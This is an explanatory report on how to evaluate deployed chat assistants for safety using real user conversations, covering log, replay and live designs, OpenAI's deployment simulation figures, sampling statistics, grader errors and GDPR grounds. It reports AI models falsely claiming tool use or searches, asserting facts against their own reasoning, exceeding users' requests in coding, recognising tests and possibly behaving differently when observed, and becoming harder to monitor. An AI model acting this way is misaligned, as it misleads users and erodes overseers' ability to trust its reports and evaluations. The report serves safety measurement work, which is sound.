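# Evaluating the safety of a deployed AI model on real user conversations: oversight, data access, ethics review and resources

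## What it means to evaluate a deployed model on real user conversations

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether, and how often, an AI model harms or misleads people. Most safety evaluations happen before release, when testers write questions and scenarios, give them to the model and score its answers. An evaluation on real user conversations examines what people typed into a chatbot and how it answered, and counts the failures. Those conversations are private and stored on the servers of the company that built the model, so a study of them needs lawyers, an ethics committee and a contract before the analysis can begin.

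### The basic terms

A deployed model is an AI model that the public or customers already use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, defines the post-deployment period as starting when a system goes into "at least partial working operation", so a trial release to a few thousand customers counts. The developer is the company that built the model and holds the records of its use.

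User traffic consists of the requests people send to a deployed model and the conversations around them. It can include more than text. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat, a public dataset of about a million chatbot conversations from users who had agreed to their release, and also collected request headers, the technical data a browser sends with a message. A developer's own records may include uploaded files, the model's calls to tools such as web search, and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer and which outsiders seldom see.

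A misbehaviour rate is the share of conversations in which the model does a defined unwanted thing. If 40 conversations in a sample of 20,000 contain it, the rate is 0.2%. Because 20,000 conversations are too many to read by hand, a grader, which is an AI model with fixed instructions, labels each one. The measured rate is therefore the share of conversations that the grader flags, and its accuracy depends on the grader's instructions. Some rates are counted per answer instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, reports failures per 100,000 assistant turns, where a turn is a single answer. A conversation with ten answers gives the model ten chances to fail, so a rate per conversation will usually be higher than a rate per turn, and the two can't be compared directly.

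### Why written tests are not enough

Test prompts are a poor guide to how often a model fails in use because testers don't choose them in proportion to what users ask. They prefer prompts that are difficult or dangerous, or that tripped up an earlier model. OpenAI has a set of the last kind, and figures from Williams and colleagues show how far its results can differ from daily use. On prompts seeking help with non-violent crime, unsafe answers fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to zero with GPT-5.4. In real traffic, the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 answers. The test result alone would have suggested that the problem was solved. Test sets also cover only the failures that somebody thought of beforehand, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pointed out in 2024 when it introduced a tool for finding unforeseen patterns in conversations. Written tests are still needed for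 rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its traffic-based method can detect failures only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages, so testers have to provoke the rarer ones.

Models can also often tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own earlier runs and classify each as a test or real use. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each type of traditional test, and 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious cues such as exam-style questions seem to have given most of the tests away. Models' own remarks understate this ability. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats what a model writes about being tested as a lower bound, and in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) a simple classifier trained on internal activations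 could separate test prompts from deployment prompts, though imperfectly, in all six models studied. Recognising a test may not change how a model behaves, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats the two separately. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares the concern to psychology experiments, where people behave differently when they know the conditions of the test. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 holds that some models do alter their behaviour in this way. The evidence that models recognise tests is strong, but how much this inflates a given model's scores for a given failure is much less certain.

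### Three designs, and what each does to users

A log study examines conversations that have already taken place. It changes who or what software reads a conversation, and for what purpose, but not what the user sees. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes one such project, in which three outside research groups studied Claude conversations through Anthropic Insights, a system where Claude answers questions about many conversations and people see only grouped results. A log study measures what the deployed model did with the tools and instructions it had, but it cannot show what a different model would have done.

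A replay study tests a model on past user conversations. The researchers take the opening of a conversation, up to and including one of the user's messages, and delete everything after it. They then have a model write the next answer and grade that answer, which no user sees. OpenAI uses this design, under the name Deployment Simulation, to estimate how a model will behave before release. Users probably never expected their words to be used this way, but none of them receives a worse answer because of it. If the replayed model could send real emails or edit real files, the replay could cause the harm it was meant to predict, so the researchers have to simulate the tools, and a poor simulation distorts the estimate. There is also no user to reply to the new answer, so the study can't detect failures that build up over several further exchanges.

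A live experiment changes what some users receive and compares the results. For example, the developer might give a random half of users an assistant with new instructions on how to respond to distress, and leave the other half with the old ones. Of the three designs, only this one can show cause and effect in people. A log study might find that users who got a warmer answer came back calmer the next day, but perhaps users who were already calmer prompted warmer answers. Random assignment removes that doubt. The drawback is that some people get an answer the researchers suspect is worse, and most of them will not know they are in an experiment. That hardly matters for a question about the layout of a table, but it may rule the design out for a question about suicide.

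### Who has a stake

The developer wants to find failures early and benefits from a credible outside check. But a study can also expose trade secrets, breach promises to customers, show others how to get around the model's safeguards, or produce an embarrassing number. Fear of exposing trade secrets has already shaped negotiations. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, drawing on Reuters, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

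An evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that assesses the model. It wants enough access to reach a sound judgement and the freedom to publish it. It risks becoming dependent on the developer, which usually picks its evaluators and can decline to invite them back. An evaluator that accepts too little access also risks lending credibility to a figure it could not check. A university has similar interests, but it also wants to ask its own research questions and publish work that others can reproduce, and it is responsible for the conduct of its staff and students. According to Anthropic, academic researchers have so far had a poor choice between analyses from developers, which often answer the developers' own questions, and public datasets, which lean towards casual use.

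Users have a reason to want the study done, because they want an assistant that does not lie to them or endanger them. They also want to keep their conversations private, and many do not know what happens to those conversations now. In Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* (2025), Jennifer King and her team reviewed 28 policy documents from six leading US developers. All six companies fed user inputs back into their models, and the documents were often unclear about users' rights. A leak could let someone link a named person to a chat about their bankruptcy or infer that someone has a serious illness, two examples given in Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

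People mentioned in chats are in an even weaker position than users. When a user asks how to help a suicidal sister, only the user has accepted the developer's terms, and the sister may not know that the conversation exists. The user cannot consent on her behalf through an account setting, and the researchers have no practical way to ask her.

Business customers worry about confidentiality because their staff paste contracts and unannounced plans into the assistant, often under an agreement that the developer will keep such material to itself. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work warning that these agreements can prevent sharing altogether. OpenAI, in its replay work on ChatGPT, and Anthropic, in its project with outside researchers, both excluded enterprise customers and traffic from the API, the interface through which other companies build the model into their own products. That was prudent,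 but the resulting figures describe consumer use and don't include a rate for the assistant inside a bank or a hospital.

The institutional review board, or IRB, is a committee that reviews research on people before it starts; many countries call it a research ethics committee. It checks that the risks to those people are small and worth taking, and that the researchers have either obtained consent or have a good reason for going without it. The regulator may be two bodies with different aims. A data protection authority enforces the rules on using personal data and will prefer that few people handle it. A body responsible for AI safety needs reliable evidence about the model, and anyone outside the developer needs at least indirect access to the same data to supply that evidence.

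### Why the developer holds the evidence against itself

User conversations accumulate on the developer's servers as a by-product of running the service, and no one else has a copy. The developer has promised users to keep these conversations private, so the rules that protect users also shield the developer from scrutiny, whether or not it wants that. Writing for OpenAI, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) acknowledge in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the most informative evidence about a leading model is often available only to the company that built it. Even outside evaluators with very close access may not see this evidence. NDTV reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk teams, but no access to customer data.

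A developer that studies its own logs decides which conversations to leave out, writes the grader's instructions, chooses which results to release, and may also supply the grader. Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI model to compare OpenAI's models with those of competitors, and they concede that the grader may have been biased towards OpenAI's models. A second grader produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

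Readers have to take a developer's count on trust. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, says in Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." That doesn't make developers' figures false. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts before they looked at the outcomes and reported that one failure was 21 times more common than they had predicted, which is more candid than a company bent on flattering itself would be.

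### An invented example

The following case is invented. A university, a nonprofit evaluator and a developer want to study the developer's chat assistant, which several million people use. They want to know how often the assistant does two things:

- **Case (a):** it falsely claims to have used a tool, for instance by telling the user that it searched the web when it made no search.
- **Case (b):** it answers badly when a user mentions suicide.

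Case (a) is low in sensitivity. A grader can settle most instances from the record of tool calls, and the finding reveals almost nothing about the user, although the surrounding conversation could be about anything, including a divorce. Case (b) is highly sensitive because just picking out the relevant conversations produces a list of people who may be in danger or who fear for someone else. Deciding what counts as a bad answer also takes clinical judgement. A grader can easily spot an answer that describes a method, but a cold or evasive answer is harder to score.

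The two failures probably differ in frequency as well. For GPT-5.4 in ordinary use, Williams and colleagues measured 206.8 answers per 100,000 that misstated or invented tool results, about one in 480, and 3.7 per 100,000 that gave unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide, about one in 27,000. These categories are only roughly similar to the two failures, and the figures give only a sense of scale. The second figure is a share of all answers, whereas case (b) concerns the share of bad answers among conversations that mention suicide. That share could be far higher, and measuring it requires finding those conversations first.

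The three partners have seven matters to settle. The order counts, because each answer narrows the choices after it:

1. **The design.** Will they run a log study, a replay study or a live experiment, on which part of the traffic, and with how many conversations?
2. **The legal grounds.** May the developer use conversations it already holds for this purpose, and may it involve outsiders?
3. **The route to the data.** If the developer's records are out of reach, can the partners get conversations from users who volunteer them, or through a regulator or a court?
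4. **The protected access.** Will the outsiders read conversations, work with de-identified data (names and account links removed, though a person might still be recognised), or see grouped results only?
5. **The ethics review.** Which committee reviews the study, and what happens if the researchers come across a user in danger?
6. **The contract and its oversight.** Who may publish, who may demand a redaction (the removal of a passage or result), and who settles a dispute about one?
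7. **The money and staff.** Who pays, and does the payment compromise the evaluator? Nobody can price the study properly until the other six answers are in, but a small group would do well to make a rough guess before it starts on the first.

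## Choosing the design, the traffic and the sample size

The design determines what permission a study needs, so the partners should choose the design before they hire a lawyer. A log study needs the right to use stored conversations for a new purpose and someone who is allowed to read them. A replay study needs both, and it also feeds private messages to a second model, often an unreleased one that the developer won't share with outsiders. A live experiment puts users at risk while it runs, because it can give them worse answers than they would otherwise have had, which a log study can't do. An ethics committee can stop the experiment halfway, but it can't undo a bad reply already sent to someone in distress.

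The least intrusive design that can answer the question is usually the sensible choice. In case (a), where the assistant falsely claims to have used a tool, a log study measures how often the current model does this. If the developer wants to know whether its next model will be worse, the partners need a replay. They need a live experiment only for a question about effects on people, such as whether rewording an answer leads more users in distress to open a crisis line link.

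### How OpenAI's replay study worked

Deployment Simulation, the OpenAI method introduced above, is a useful model because Williams and colleagues published their predictions, their errors and their later corrections. The method has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the older model and cuts each conversation off there.
2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next answer, in a setting that imitates the real product.
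3. **Audit.** An automated pipeline searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
4. **Estimate.** The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each one and counts the flagged answers. The share of flagged answers is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic from the new model. It checks whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were.

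The fifth step distinguishes the method from an ordinary test score because it can show that the forecast was wrong. It requires fresh production data, so an evaluator needs access to the developer's traffic to carry it out.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Software first removed account identifiers and identifying details, so the conversations were de-identified. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* calls them anonymized, which is a stronger claim and a different category in European law.

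Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, checked the last answer in each conversation for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, help with self-harm and encouragement of delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background.

Only the GPT-5.4 predictions were real forecasts, since the team studied the earlier models after their results were known. It filed its first predictions in a public registry on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April, after the release. According to the paper, nobody on the team inspected the production results until 21 April, so the new predictions were still blind to the outcome. Outsiders can check the filing dates, but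 not when the team first inspected the results.

### How the three hypotheses fared

The team registered three hypotheses. The first two compare the simulation with a rival forecast by means of a scoring rule. If a forecast gives a category the rate *p*, and graders flag *K* of *N* real answers, the forecast's loss is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A low loss means the observed count was unsurprising given the forecast. The team averaged the difference in loss across the categories and estimated how often chance alone would favour the simulation at least as much.

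**The results did not support the first hypothesis**, which was that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's failure rates better than assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was no lower (p = 0.6567). The average depended mainly on a few common failures. For inventing or misstating tool results, the simulation predicted 198.2 per 100,000 answers and the observed rate was 206.8, while GPT-5.2's rate was 65.0. For presenting facts as true against the model's own reasoning, the simulation predicted 127.2 and the observed rate was 322.3, so GPT-5.2's rate of 267.7 was much closer. The effects of these two results on the average almost cancelled out, and a large error on a third failure, described below, made the simulation's average loss the higher of the two.

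The simulation's estimates were closer than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer that already tracks its misbehaviour rates therefore has a decent forecast without the simulation, which helps mainly when the new model differs from the old one. However, the developer can't know beforehand which categories will change.

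**The second hypothesis got qualified support.** The hypothesis was that the simulation would beat estimates based on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of prompts that earlier models had handled badly. The simulation did better in 6 of the 9 categories that both methods covered. But after seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake in how it had calculated the rival estimates. Correcting it improved those estimates and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmatory, and they are right, although the correction gives little reason for suspicion because it weakened the case for their own method.

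**The evidence was consistent with the third hypothesis**, which held that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more. The audit found none. At that rate, a new behaviour would occur about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the team assumed that its audit would spot anything that occurred at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is thin, because it comes from only one earlier behaviour, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1 and which the audit would have caught had OpenAI run it at the time.

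### The 92% and the 21-fold miss

The study's best-known figure is that, where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 92% of the time, against 54% for Challenging Prompts. That is 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Only four of the 13 came from the GPT-5.4 forecast, and the simulation got all four right while Challenging Prompts got two. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where the prompts had produced no unsafe answers from any model and so predicted no change. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation is probably better at predicting direction, but 13 cases are too few to establish by how much.

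The simulation's estimates of rates were usually good. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be estimated as about 15 or 7. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but graders found 35.2 in real traffic, about 21 times as many. GPT-5.2's earlier rate of 11.0 would have been a closer estimate.

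Williams and colleagues looked for the cause by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Since the model and the conversations match, any gap between that replay and real traffic must come from the simulated setting. The simulated setting caused most of the large errors. If it had imitated the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that it had generated answers through different software from the live product's, and says it has since fixed this. An outside evaluator is likely to have a worse version of the same problem, because it knows less about the live system. This is a serious weakness for case (a), since calculator hacking is itself a false claim about using a tool.

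Tool use remains the hard part of a replay, since a coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files. To keep the replay away from live systems, OpenAI had a second model simulate the tools' replies. It tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, asking another model to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated. When the simulating model had no extra material, the judging model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5% when the simulating model could consult the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only network services. If the sessions were indistinguishable, it would be 50%. Few outside evaluators could assemble all of these resources. OpenAI has continued to use this kind of replay, and reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding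 tasks for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether the replayed model could tell

A replay should also reduce evaluation awareness, because the prompts come from real people, and the results support this. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly every traditional evaluation as a test, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Many of its false positives involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

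The team also searched the model's chain of thought for two signs of awareness. The model reasoned about how its work is overseen in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76.0% of runs in the traditional tests. It explicitly stated that someone was testing its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in alignment tests. On all three measures, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

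The evidence suggests that replayed conversations give the model no more obvious cues that it is being tested than real ones do. This is a little weaker than The Decoder's conclusion that the model doesn't realise it is being tested. The comparison was also easy, since GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own deployment. When a new model continues a conversation that an older model began, the difference in style might be a cue.

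### The traffic OpenAI left out

Williams and colleagues say that their rates best represent the traffic left after several exclusions, each of which narrows the claim in a different way. Most of these exclusions follow from promises and legal limits, which the next section covers.

| Traffic left out | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| Temporary chats, which don't appear in a user's history | People may choose this mode for the subjects they least want on record. The rates for self-harm and mental health could be off in either direction. |
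| Employee traffic | Little is lost. Staff often probe a model on purpose, so the public rate is probably cleaner without them. |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | The rates don't cover work inside companies, where a false claim to have finished a task may cost more. |
| API traffic | The rates don't cover products that other firms build on the model, with their own instructions and sometimes with more vulnerable users. |
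| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | The main rates leave out much of the work in which the model acts on files and systems instead of only answering. |
| Conversations with attachments | The rates can't include false claims to have read a document or looked at a photo. OpenAI left these out for technical reasons. |
| Users who don't allow their data to improve models | These users may be more careful about privacy, and may ask about different things. Nobody can measure the difference without analysing their chats. |

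Omitting Codex matters more as models do more by themselves. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says the model went beyond users' requests in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. A study confined to ordinary chats could easily miss such a change. Besides omitting Codex, the study covered only the Thinking models, so its rates don't describe versions that answer without lengthy reasoning.

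The claim that "the assistant gives unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of 100,000 answers" is therefore too broad. An accurate claim would name the model, the two weeks in March 2026 and the type of account, and would say that the conversations had no attachments. A regulator who wants to know about a therapy app built on the same model needs these details to see that the figure doesn't cover the app.

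The partners should choose the period as carefully as the type of traffic. In the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. Product changes may explain some of that variation, since OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions during the same months. A study comparing one week before a release with one week after could easily attribute an ordinary fluctuation to the new model. The partners should cover several weeks and ask the developer for a dated list of product changes.

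### Uniform and targeted samples

OpenAI's replay used uniform sampling, in which every eligible message has the same chance of selection. Estimating a rate for all traffic requires a sample with known chances of selection. Uniform sampling is wasteful, however, because almost every conversation it selects is harmless.

Targeted sampling selects conversations that are likely to contain problems. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search of past ChatGPT conversations for those in which the user's mood got worse. AI judges then assessed whether the assistant's behavior might have caused the change, and gave each problem a severity score from 0 to 7. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

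The method finds problems that a replay would miss. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the assistant wrote one that deleted entire rows, with no warning or backup. The fault became apparent only when the user ran the macro and complained, which would not happen in a replay. Another user, who had just felt an earthquake, kept questioning the assistant's account of it, while the assistant insisted on a different, weaker earthquake.

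The number of problems in a targeted sample does not give a misbehaviour rate. The search is also more likely to find failures that upset people. A user who believes a false claim about a web search has no reason to be annoyed, and a user whose delusion the assistant encourages may be delighted. The AI judges did find some problems that users had apparently not noticed, but only in conversations where the mood had turned negative for some reason. Doubling the share of bad conversations halves the reading, which helps with a common failure but makes little difference for one that occurs once in ten million conversations. OpenAI has since introduced a method called LASER, which it describes as a combination of simple statistical classifiers and reasoning models that picks out conversations worth evaluating.

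A study can use both kinds of sampling if it records how likely each conversation was to be chosen. Suppose a developer has a million conversations and a fast filter marks 10,000 of them as suspicious. The team grades 5,000 of the marked conversations and finds 100 failures, which scales up to 200. It also grades 5,000 of the other 990,000 and finds one failure, which scales up to 198. The estimate is 398 failures in a million, or about 40 per 100,000, and half of it comes from a single conversation. Williams and colleagues recommend this approach, called stratified sampling, for rare and serious failures. As the example shows, it works well only if the filter catches most of the failures.

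### How many conversations are enough

If a team checks *N* conversations and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*N*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 20,000 conversations without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.015%, or about one in 6,700. An assistant with five million conversations a day could still fail up to 750 times a day.

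By the same rule, an evaluator needs a sample of about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs once in 10 million. With a sample of one million, the chance is only about 10%. A larger budget won't solve this for most evaluators, who will have to rely on written tests instead.

Measuring a failure rate takes far more data than detecting a failure. The precision depends mainly on the number of failures found. For a rare failure, the 95% margin of error, as a fraction of the rate, is about 1.96 divided by the square root of that number. A margin of 20% therefore requires about 96 failures. At 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, finding 96 takes about 960,000 conversations. The table applies both rules to several rates, counting one answer per conversation.

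| True rate | Sample for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Sample to measure the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 206.8 per 100,000 (GPT-5.4 misstating or inventing tool results) | 1,450 | 46,000 |
| 10 per 100,000 | 30,000 | 960,000 |
| 3.7 per 100,000 (GPT-5.4 giving unsafe help with self-harm) | 81,000 | 2.6 million |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 19 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 960 million |

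Even OpenAI's large samples leave some of its comparisons uncertain. For example, the rate of unsafe help with non-violent crime was slightly lower for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 had roughly 26 flagged answers in about 200,000 conversations, and GPT-5.4 had roughly 80 in about 700,000. A difference of that size could easily be chance, so the data don't establish that the real rate fell.

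These calculations assume that conversations are independent, which is rarely quite true. One person may hold fifty conversations about the same delusion, and a team learns much less from fifty failures in one user's conversations than from one failure with each of fifty users. Teams usually take one conversation per user or widen the margin of error. Both require knowing which conversations came from the same user, but de-identification removes the account links. The developer can replace each account with a random code before the analysis, but the partners have to ask for this early, because a code that links a person's chats also makes that person easier to recognise.

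### Why someone must read the flagged chats

When a failure is rare, even a grader with a very low error rate can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. For example, suppose a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, and a grader catches every case but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it will flag the 10 real failures and about 100 harmless conversations. Only about 9% of its flags are correct, and counting them all as failures would give about 11 times the true rate.

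Real graders can do much worse. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) used a language model to filter chats between players on the gaming platform Roblox. On 2,000 hand-labelled conversations, 31% of the model's flags were correct, and it caught 71% of the unsafe chats. Chats between players differ from conversations with an assistant, and the researchers used the filter only to narrow down what they had to examine. Still, a partner who promises a near-perfect grader should have to show results from a similar test.

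In principle, a team can correct the count without reading the flags. If it knows the grader's false-positive rate and its recall, meaning the share of real failures that it catches, then

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

When failures are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can make this correction badly wrong. In the example above, the grader flags 0.11% of conversations, and subtracting the false-positive rate of 0.10% gives the correct estimate of 0.01%. If the team had wrongly put the false-positive rate at 0.09%, the estimate would double to 0.02%. To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 20%, the team would need about 96,000 harmless conversations labelled by people.

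Reading the flagged conversations takes much less work. In a sample of 960,000 conversations, the same grader would flag about 1,060, which one person could read in 53 hours at three minutes each. That person would need permission, though, and would see the most sensitive conversations in the sample. The partners can assign the reading to the developer's staff, the evaluator or both, but if nobody may read the flagged conversations, the partners can't tell whether the study's rate is off by a factor of 11.

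Reading only the flagged conversations doesn't reveal the failures that the grader missed. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot called Ash, looked for such failures in a random sample of 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Psychologists read sessions that an AI judge had flagged and the product's own safety classifier had not. Clinicians also read 600 random conversations without knowing what either system had decided. If 600 conversations contained no missed risk, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the share of conversations with a missed risk at 0.5%.

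That is a sensible check on a product where many users are in distress, but it is much too weak for rare failures. A rate of 0.5% is 500 per 100,000, or 50 times the rate in the example. To learn how many rare failures a grader misses, the partners have to test it on a set of conversations with many known failures. Sheahan tested OpenAI's judges this way on a mixture of real traffic and conversations in which people had deliberately provoked bad behaviour. Newer models were better than older ones at finding problems and judging how serious they were. But provoked failures may be easier to spot than those that occur naturally, which is the weakness of such a set.

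Some failures are visible only in the chain of thought. For example, OpenAI counts a claim as fabricated when the model presents it as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. An evaluator who sees only the answer can tell that the claim is wrong, but not that the model had reason to doubt it. Access to the reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is harder to detect misbehaviour by reading what the model writes as it works. If a grader finds fewer failures in a newer model, the partners should check that the failures haven't just become harder to see.

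### A plan for the invented study

For case (a), the partners could run a log study on a uniform sample of 50,000 recent conversations. If the assistant resembles GPT-5.4, about 100 of them will contain a false claim about a tool, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. A grader with 0.1% false positives would add about 50 wrong flags, and one person could read all 150 flagged conversations in a day. The developer has to supply the record of tool calls, because the text of a conversation doesn't show whether a search took place.

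Case (b), bad answers to users who mention suicide, needs a targeted sample. Suppose one conversation in 500 mentions suicide and the assistant answers 2% of those badly. Both figures are guesses that a small pilot should replace. Measuring the 2% rate to within a fifth of its value would take about 4,700 conversations that mention suicide, and finding those would mean searching about 2.4 million. The search would miss people who hint at suicide without naming it, so clinicians should also read a random sample of the conversations it did not select.

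Clinicians would then have to read every flagged answer and some unflagged ones, in conversations where users may have written things they have told nobody else. If the developer can't permit that, the partners can still count answers that describe a method of suicide, but they should not try to count cold or evasive ones.

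## The legal grounds for using conversations a developer already holds

Both parts of the hypothetical study require people to read private conversations. In case (a), where the assistant falsely claims to have used a tool, someone must read about 150 flagged conversations. In case (b), where the assistant responds badly to users who mention suicide, clinicians must read many more. The developer already holds the conversations, but it collected them to run a chat service. The legal questions are whether it may now use them for a study, and whether the university and the nonprofit may take part.

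Europe has the most detailed rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data (information that relates to an identifiable person). It applies to a US developer that offers its assistant to people in the EU. A conversation stored under a user's account is personal data when the developer holds it.

In April 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*. The guidelines don't bind the courts and may change after consultation, but they are still the best guide to how the authorities would treat a complaint about a study of conversation logs.

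### Who answers for the data

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data are used. The developer is the controller for its consumer chats. The evaluator's role depends on which of these decisions it makes, regardless of the role named in the contract.

| What the evaluator does | Likely role | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the study protocol together with the developer | Joint controller | The partners must agree in writing who does what. A user can claim damages from any of them. |
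| Runs an analysis that the developer has specified | Processor | The evaluator must keep to the developer's instructions. |
| Receives data and decides alone what to study | Separate controller | The evaluator needs its own legal basis and carries its own duties. |

An evaluator can become a joint controller without seeing a conversation. If the nonprofit helps decide which conversations to sample and what the grader looks for, it shares responsibility even if it receives only a table of counts. But paying for the study or advising on the protocol does not by itself make anyone a controller.

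A small nonprofit may prefer to be a processor, because a processor has fewer duties, but it would give up its independence. A processor that starts to pursue its own questions breaks the GDPR and becomes a controller for that part of the work. In the invented study, all three partners design the protocol, so they are joint controllers, and the university and the nonprofit should budget for the resulting liability.

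### Whether the study counts as research

The GDPR makes it easier to reuse data for scientific research, so the partners have to show that they are doing some. The EDPB proposes six indicators:

- a methodical approach
- adherence to the field's ethical standards
- results that others can check and criticise
- researchers who are independent and qualified
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
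- the potential to contribute something new

A project that meets all six can presume that it qualifies. One that doesn't has to argue its case.

Companies can do scientific research in this sense and profit from it. In one of the EDPB's examples, which is close to the invented study, a start-up and a university investigate bias in generative AI together, submit the project to the university's ethics board and publish a peer-reviewed paper. A retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing does not qualify. An internal safety check whose results never leave the company falls between these cases, because it may be methodical and useful but outsiders cannot criticise it. A contract that lets the developer suppress unwelcome findings would weaken the study's legal position as well as its credibility, because the EDPB counts the freedom to publish as part of independence.

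Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a study that counts as research is presumed compatible with the purpose for which the developer collected the data. The presumption also applies when one controller passes data to another for the recipient's research. It settles only the question of purpose, so controllers still need a valid legal basis and appropriate safeguards, as the EDPB (2026) reminds them in a factsheet on the guidelines.

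Under Article 89, researchers must use anonymous data if that is enough for the purpose. Otherwise they should normally use pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and someone keeps the key. They may use directly identifying data only where the research strictly requires it.

### Consent or legitimate interests

Consent works badly as a legal basis for using stored conversations. The developer would have to ask millions of people about chats they had months ago, and those who agreed would probably differ from those who ignored the message. Many chat services have a setting that lets the company use conversations to improve its models, but that is unlikely to count as consent to outside research. The EDPB accepts broad consent to an area of research, such as oncology, but considers a bare reference to "scientific research" too vague, and a setting about product improvement doesn't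 mention outside researchers. A developer also can't make consent to unrelated research a condition of using its assistant.

The alternative is legitimate interests, which requires that the controller has a genuine interest, that the use of the data is necessary for it, and that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Measuring how often a widely used product misleads people is a genuine interest. The sample-size calculation in the protocol helps to show necessity, because if 50,000 conversations are enough for case (a), the partners can't justify taking five million. In the balancing step, the EDPB gives scientific research considerable weight but also asks what users would reasonably expect. Users might expect the developer to check its assistant for errors, but fewer would expect a university to read their conversations.

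Safeguards can change the outcome of the legitimate-interests balancing test if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. One such safeguard would be to exclude people who have declined to let their data be used to improve the models, although this makes the sample less representative. Joint controllers can rely on different legal bases, and a public university may need a different basis from its partners because public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks. The university can use the public-interest basis if national law gives it a research mandate.

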